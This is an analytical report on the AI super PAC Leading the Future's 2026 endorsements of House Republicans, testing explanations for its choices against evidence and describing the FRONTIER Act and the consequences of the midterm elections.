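Defending Our Values, which supported Republicans who favoured stronger rules, had about $315,000 in cash at the end of June, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million even after its transfers. In July, Public First Action launched a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project came too late to influence either round of endorsements.

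### Leading the Future and the White House

According to Transformer, the White House was displeased with Leading the Future because of the group's ties to Democrats, even though the two wanted similar laws and shared donors. Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman had given heavily to both the group and Trump's side.

When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the group would align itself with Sacks's approach to regulation and support politicians in both parties. On this account, working with Democrats was a way to achieve the president's policy. The Senate's makeup supports that argument, since most bills there need 60 votes and Republicans held only 53 seats. But a White House trying to keep its party's majority had good reason to dislike any group that helped Democrats win elections, whatever those Democrats thought about AI.

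Trump's allies then created an alternative. On 30 March, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched the Innovation Council, which Sacks backed. Bloomberg's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported its planned budget as $100 million. Leading the Future published its list of House Republicans 17 days after the launch.

The new group was much less active than its budget implied. Almost three months after the group launched, Transformer found no election spending by it in federal or state records. An officer had filed to dissolve the group's nonprofit on 29 April and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. A related PAC had closed the next day. A spokesperson said that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were still accurate and that its plans had never involved that PAC. Nonprofits can spend on advocacy without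 reporting it quickly, so the group may have done more than the records showed.

Despite the tension, Leading the Future and Trump mostly supported the same Republicans. Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan when the group made its April pledge, and he backed Letlow, Alme and Hern before it promised them money in May. Barr, Gaines and Kingston also had his endorsement. The quarrel seems to have been about the Democrats the group supported and its staff, and the group did not oppose Trump's choices in these races.

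### What absence from a "first round" can prove

The group endorsed 12 of about 217 House Republicans in April, leaving out roughly 94% of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the 217 supported preemption and that the group chose only from those 150. Before the announcement, a randomly chosen member would have had a 69% chance (150 in 217) of being a supporter. For a member left off the list, the chance would be 67% (138 in 205). Absence from the list would therefore barely change a reader's estimate, even if the group never endorsed an opponent of preemption.

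The name "first round" implied that more endorsements would follow. The group endorsed Guthrie and Scalise within five weeks, so their omission from the first list was not a rejection. Neither round included Speaker Mike Johnson, although he had publicly welcomed the White House framework. Barry Moore of Alabama, a House Republican running for the Senate, was also left out of both rounds, yet American Mission spent $330,000 on his campaign in June, more than it is known to have spent on any of the twelve.

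Advertisements against a Republican would be much better evidence that the group had rejected that person, but it is not known to have paid for any. PaidForPolitics lists $8.2 million in spending by the network against candidates, all of it against Bores, a Democrat.

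## How to test the explanations for the choice

Leading the Future has not explained why it picked these twelve members, so outsiders have to infer its motives. The group may have wanted to reward members who already agreed with it, gain access to the people who control the House agenda, show loyalty to President Trump's party, build a record of wins, or signal to undecided members that support was available. It could have had several of these motives, but each leads to different expectations about whom a group endorses, when, and how much it spends.

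| Motive | Whom the group would endorse | When | How much it would spend | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Members with the clearest records on preemption | Soon after a bill, vote or public statement | Enough to protect a friend in trouble | The group skips strong supporters and picks members with no record |
| Access | Leaders, chairmen and members of the committees that handle AI | Before the House writes or schedules a bill | Most for powerful members in danger | The group picks members with little power ahead of chairmen |
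| Loyalty | Republicans close to Trump | When its relations with the White House are poor | Little, since the announcement is the gesture | It openly supports Democrats, or a Republican whom Trump opposes |
| Record of wins | Incumbents in safe seats | Late, ideally after the primary | Very little per seat | It endorses in doubtful races, or never advertises its success rate |
| Signal | Well-known members from several parts of the party | Before undecided members commit themselves | Visible sums for at least some allies | It leaves an ally without help in a hard race |

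### How well each motive fits

A group that rewards agreement would choose Obernolte first. But Michael Baumgartner, despite his bill against state AI rules, was not endorsed until the second round, while seven members with almost no AI record were in the first. Public agreement therefore explains little of the list. The seven may well have agreed with the group in private, as its phrase "engaged with the industry" suggests. Outsiders cannot check this, however, and because private agreement could explain any endorsement, it does not help predict which members the group would choose.

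The access explanation fits Emmer and Reschenthaler, who count the party's votes; Jack, who sits on the Rules Committee; and the four first-round members who sit on Energy and Commerce. It does not fit Yakym or the five-week wait to endorse Guthrie and Scalise. If the group planned both rounds together, the order of the endorsements is only weak evidence against the explanation. The 22 members in the two rounds include the majority leader, the whip and his deputy, two committee chairmen and six members of Energy and Commerce, so the access explanation looks stronger for both rounds than for the first alone.

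Spending is a stricter test of the access explanation. White attributes the crypto industry's support for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska to his seat on the Banking Committee. When Ricketts faced a competitive election, the crypto network Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his challenger. The twelve incumbents held safe seats, so Leading the Future had no comparable chance to show how much it valued them.

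Loyalty to Trump explains how Leading the Future presented the list better than it explains which incumbents the group chose. The group gave the story to Breitbart and credited the administration, but it had just endorsed five House Democrats, which an organisation trying mainly to prove its loyalty would have avoided. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's money goes to willing champions "regardless of political affiliation".

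All twelve were good choices for a group that wanted easy wins. The timing fits that explanation less well, because only Gill and Pfluger had already had their primaries. The group is also not known to have used the twelve to advertise a success rate.

The signalling explanation fits the mix of members, since a libertarian could look to one of the twelve and a Trump loyalist to another. American Mission's spending on Obernolte and the group's record of meeting its pledges made the implied offer believable. However, the group apparently published the list only through one news outlet, which is a strange choice if it wanted every undecided member to notice. If the signal worked, more Republicans should have started sponsoring AI legislation or speaking in favor of preemption after April.

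### Where the explanations predict the same names

Emmer's endorsement fits all five explanations, so it cannot help much in choosing between them. He was an ally on crypto, which made him a likely ally on AI. He also ran the vote count, belonged to Trump's party, held a safe seat and was well known to his colleagues.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Observing a name multiplies the odds between two explanations by

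P(name | access) / P(name | wins).

Suppose a group seeking access and a group collecting wins would each have had an 80% chance of endorsing Emmer. His endorsement then doesn't favor either explanation. But if the access-seeking group had a 5% chance of endorsing some obscure member in a safe seat and the win-collecting group had a 20% chance, that member's endorsement would multiply the odds of the win-collecting explanation over the access explanation by four.

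The access and win-collecting explanations often predict the same endorsements because party leaders tend to hold safe seats. A leader who could lose at home has less time to raise money and campaign for colleagues. Powerful members in close races would be the best test, since a group seeking access would help them and a group collecting wins would avoid them, but the first round includes none. The endorsements of less powerful members, such as Yakym, slightly support the win-collecting explanation, though the group may have chosen any of them simply because they were friendly to it.

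Reward and signalling also overlap, since publicly rewarding one friend shows others what they could gain by being friendly to the group. Publicity can help separate the two, because a signal works only if other people hear about the support, while a group can reward a member quietly.

### What research on access can add

The best evidence that donations help people get meetings with members of Congress and their senior staff comes from a field experiment in Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen third of the offices that these people were donors and described them to the rest only as constituents. Of the offices told about the donations, 12.5% made the member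 of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 2.4% of the others. Offices told about the donations offered meetings with the member or any senior staff between three and four times as often as the others.

Random assignment makes it hard to explain this difference by anything except the word "donor". But the percentages represent about eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment measured who came to a meeting and didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

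In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) matched campaign contributions to committee assignments in 99 American state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014, producing more than 440,000 observations. They compared the change in a legislator's contributions after a new assignment with the change for legislators whose positions stayed the same. This comparison removes fixed differences between legislators, such as charm or a wealthy district. Interest groups gave more to legislators who joined committees that regulated their industry. They also directed considerable sums to legislators who gained power over procedure, even if those legislators did not write policy on the industry.

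This supports treating Emmer, Reschenthaler and Jack as valuable to an AI group despite their thin AI records. An earlier paper by the same two political scientists, *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (2014), compared parties that barely won a seat with parties that barely lost one. Holding the seat raised a party's share of donations in the next election by about 20 to 25 percentage points, mainly because of donations from groups that seek access. Incumbents therefore attract support from interest groups even without a special record.

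These findings apply only partly to a super PAC's endorsement. A contribution goes into an account the candidate controls, and the candidate can thank the donor for it, but a super PAC cannot contribute to candidates. Contributions also cost money, so a donor's choices show what the donor values, whereas a group can add another name to a list of endorsements almost for free. The order of events may also be reversed, since Kalla and Broockman studied whether donors get meetings, while Leading the Future said the members it endorsed had already "engaged" with it.

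Unlike ordinary donors, a super PAC can also spend millions for or against a candidate. Members may grant a group access because of what it could spend later, even if it has spent nothing on them so far. The two effects work in opposite directions, and neither study can show which is larger.

### The House bill closest to the stated goal

When Leading the Future endorsed Obernolte, he had no comprehensive AI bill. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan published their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page text would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but still let them regulate how people use the models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed outside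 organisations to check them twice a year.

Groups focused on AI safety objected immediately. Brad Carson, who also leads Public First's nonprofit, called the loss of state powers a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that states had already done far more on child safety. The trade group NetChoice supported the effort but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, despite opposition from industry, civil society and labour.

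On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties increase with a developer's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) sets out three tiers, with money measured over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties |
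|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with an annual independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

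The verifier would judge whether a developer has reduced "catastrophic risk" enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Risk reduction is adequate under the bill if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do.

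The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. These powers are much stronger than those the White House recommended in March.

On state law, the bill is narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office lists New York's RAISE Act and similar laws in California and Illinois as the targets, which suggests that the bar would cover existing laws despite the word "new". State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, and states would keep their general laws and their rules on how people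 use AI.

The FRONTIER Act contains no new protections for children from chatbots or other AI products, but it would leave state laws protecting minors in force. If Moffatt's phrase about children and families referred to federal rules, Congress would need another bill to provide them. The Act fits the phrase fairly well if Moffatt meant only that a national framework should not weaken existing protections.

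In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that Carson leads, judged the bill better than the draft but still in need of changes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies, so an ally of Leading the Future had written a bill that the president might not want. If Leading the Future campaigned for the bill anyway, that would count against the loyalty explanation. If it fought the audits, its support for "basic safety standards" would look weak.

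The bill moved slowly. On 1 September Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take it up, calling existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterm elections did not end the differences between state laws either. Any bill that Congress has not passed expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors then have to reintroduce it.

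### What the endorsed members did

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, and Obernolte is the only one of the twelve among them. The page still showed no committee action in early September. The other two Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida, were not in either round of endorsements. One of the three Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had the group's endorsement. He called the bill "not perfect" but a step in the right direction, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

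Fry, Joyce and Pfluger sat on the committee that had to consider the bill first, but did not sponsor it. This is only weak evidence against them as champions, because they may have wanted broader preemption or fewer duties for developers, and some members prefer to wait for their chairman. Emmer had no duty to sponsor it, since a whip's work begins when the leadership wants a vote. Still, the other eleven had not taken the most visible opportunity to support a national framework.

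The voting record contains little to weigh against this. The FRONTIER Act had not received a floor vote, so none of the twelve had voted on it. The Science Committee, where Obernolte, Haridopolos and McCormick sat, voted 29 to 0 to send the AI Security and Innovation Act to the full House. Obernolte wrote the substitute text, which made technical changes. The committee's Republicans describe the bill as a way to manage AI risks and improve coordination between government and industry. A unanimous vote for a bill like this does not help identify industry allies.

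### Why a matching vote would not show influence

Even if all twelve eventually vote for a national framework, their votes would not show that the endorsements influenced them. The group chose them because it expected them to be useful, and many other Republicans would vote the same way. Suppose the endorsements had no effect and each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a Trump-backed framework. All twelve would support it 28% of the time. If the group had picked members with a 97% chance, the figure would be 69%.

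Obernolte's bill shows the problem. He published the draft ten days after American Mission spent money to support him, which looks suspicious on its own, but he would very probably have written a bill without the group's help. In February, two months before the endorsement, he was already saying that the federal government had to "go first" in setting an AI framework. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) also quotes him as describing the 2025 moratorium as a "messaging amendment" that he never expected to get out of committee. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* traces several parts of the draft to his task force's 2024 report, though it notes large differences.

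The evidence would be better if a member who opposed preemption changed position after receiving support, while similar Republicans without support did not. Even then, a deal with the White House or a change in the bill could explain the switch. The comparison should also include members the group did not endorse. Including them does not help the group, because two of the three Republican sponsors had no endorsement.

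Influence can also appear in a bill's wording before anyone votes. Between June and July, the sponsors changed the draft so that only far larger companies would have to retain a licensed verifier. NetChoice had asked for changes to the audits, so industry lobbying may have played a part. But one sponsor, Scott Peters of California, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups for improving the draft. Connecting the change to Leading the Future would require records of its requests to the sponsors, not just an endorsement.

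### What the change of House control does to these allies

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. From January 2027, Democrats will choose the Speaker, chair every House committee and decide which bills reach the floor. Republicans who helped control the agenda in April 2026 will mostly have to react to it. The table assumes all six members kept their seats, as they probably did.

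| Member | Position in April 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Emmer | Majority Whip | Minority whip |
| Reschenthaler | Chief deputy whip | Depends on whether Emmer appoints him again |
| Obernolte | Policy Committee and Science subcommittee chairman | Policy Committee term ends; a Democrat chairs the subcommittee |
| Pfluger | Republican Study Committee chairman | Ben Cline takes over |
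| Joyce | Vice chairman of Energy and Commerce | A Democrat takes the post |
| Haridopolos | Science subcommittee chairman | A Democrat takes the post |

Gill, Jack and Moore will also lose their status as new members. Jack's seat on the Rules Committee, if he keeps it, will give him much less influence, because the majority uses that committee to control debate. Republicans will also have fewer committee seats, so some members may lose the assignments that made them useful to the AI industry.

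Emmer keeps real power only when Trump vetoes an AI law as too strict. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if all 435 House members vote, 146 can uphold it. Emmer's whip operation could find those votes among Republicans, which makes him more useful for stopping a strict law than for passing a lenient one. Leading the Future says it wants a law, so Emmer is worth less to it as a purely defensive ally than he was when it endorsed him in April.

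Obernolte may lose less than the others under a Democratic House because he has already written a bill with Democrats. A framework would need the approval of both the House and Trump. The next version would probably include more of what Democrats want, such as tougher duties or fewer limits on the states, and Obernolte would have to persuade Trump to sign it.

The new Congress will also test the five explanations better than the April list could. In *Money in Exile*, Powell and Grimmer (2016) found that when members of Congress lost committee seats after their party lost seats in an election, businesses overseen by those committees cut their contributions to the departing members and gave to the new ones. If Leading the Future mainly wanted access, it should now court the Democrats who will chair Energy and Commerce and its subcommittees, and lose interest in Republicans such as Joyce. A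 group rewarding agreement would keep supporting Obernolte whatever post he holds, and one trying to please Trump would keep favouring Republicans. Signalling may be harder than before, because White argues that the crypto super PACs drew much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them and that November's defeats have weakened that fear. The same could be true of a network that copied their design.
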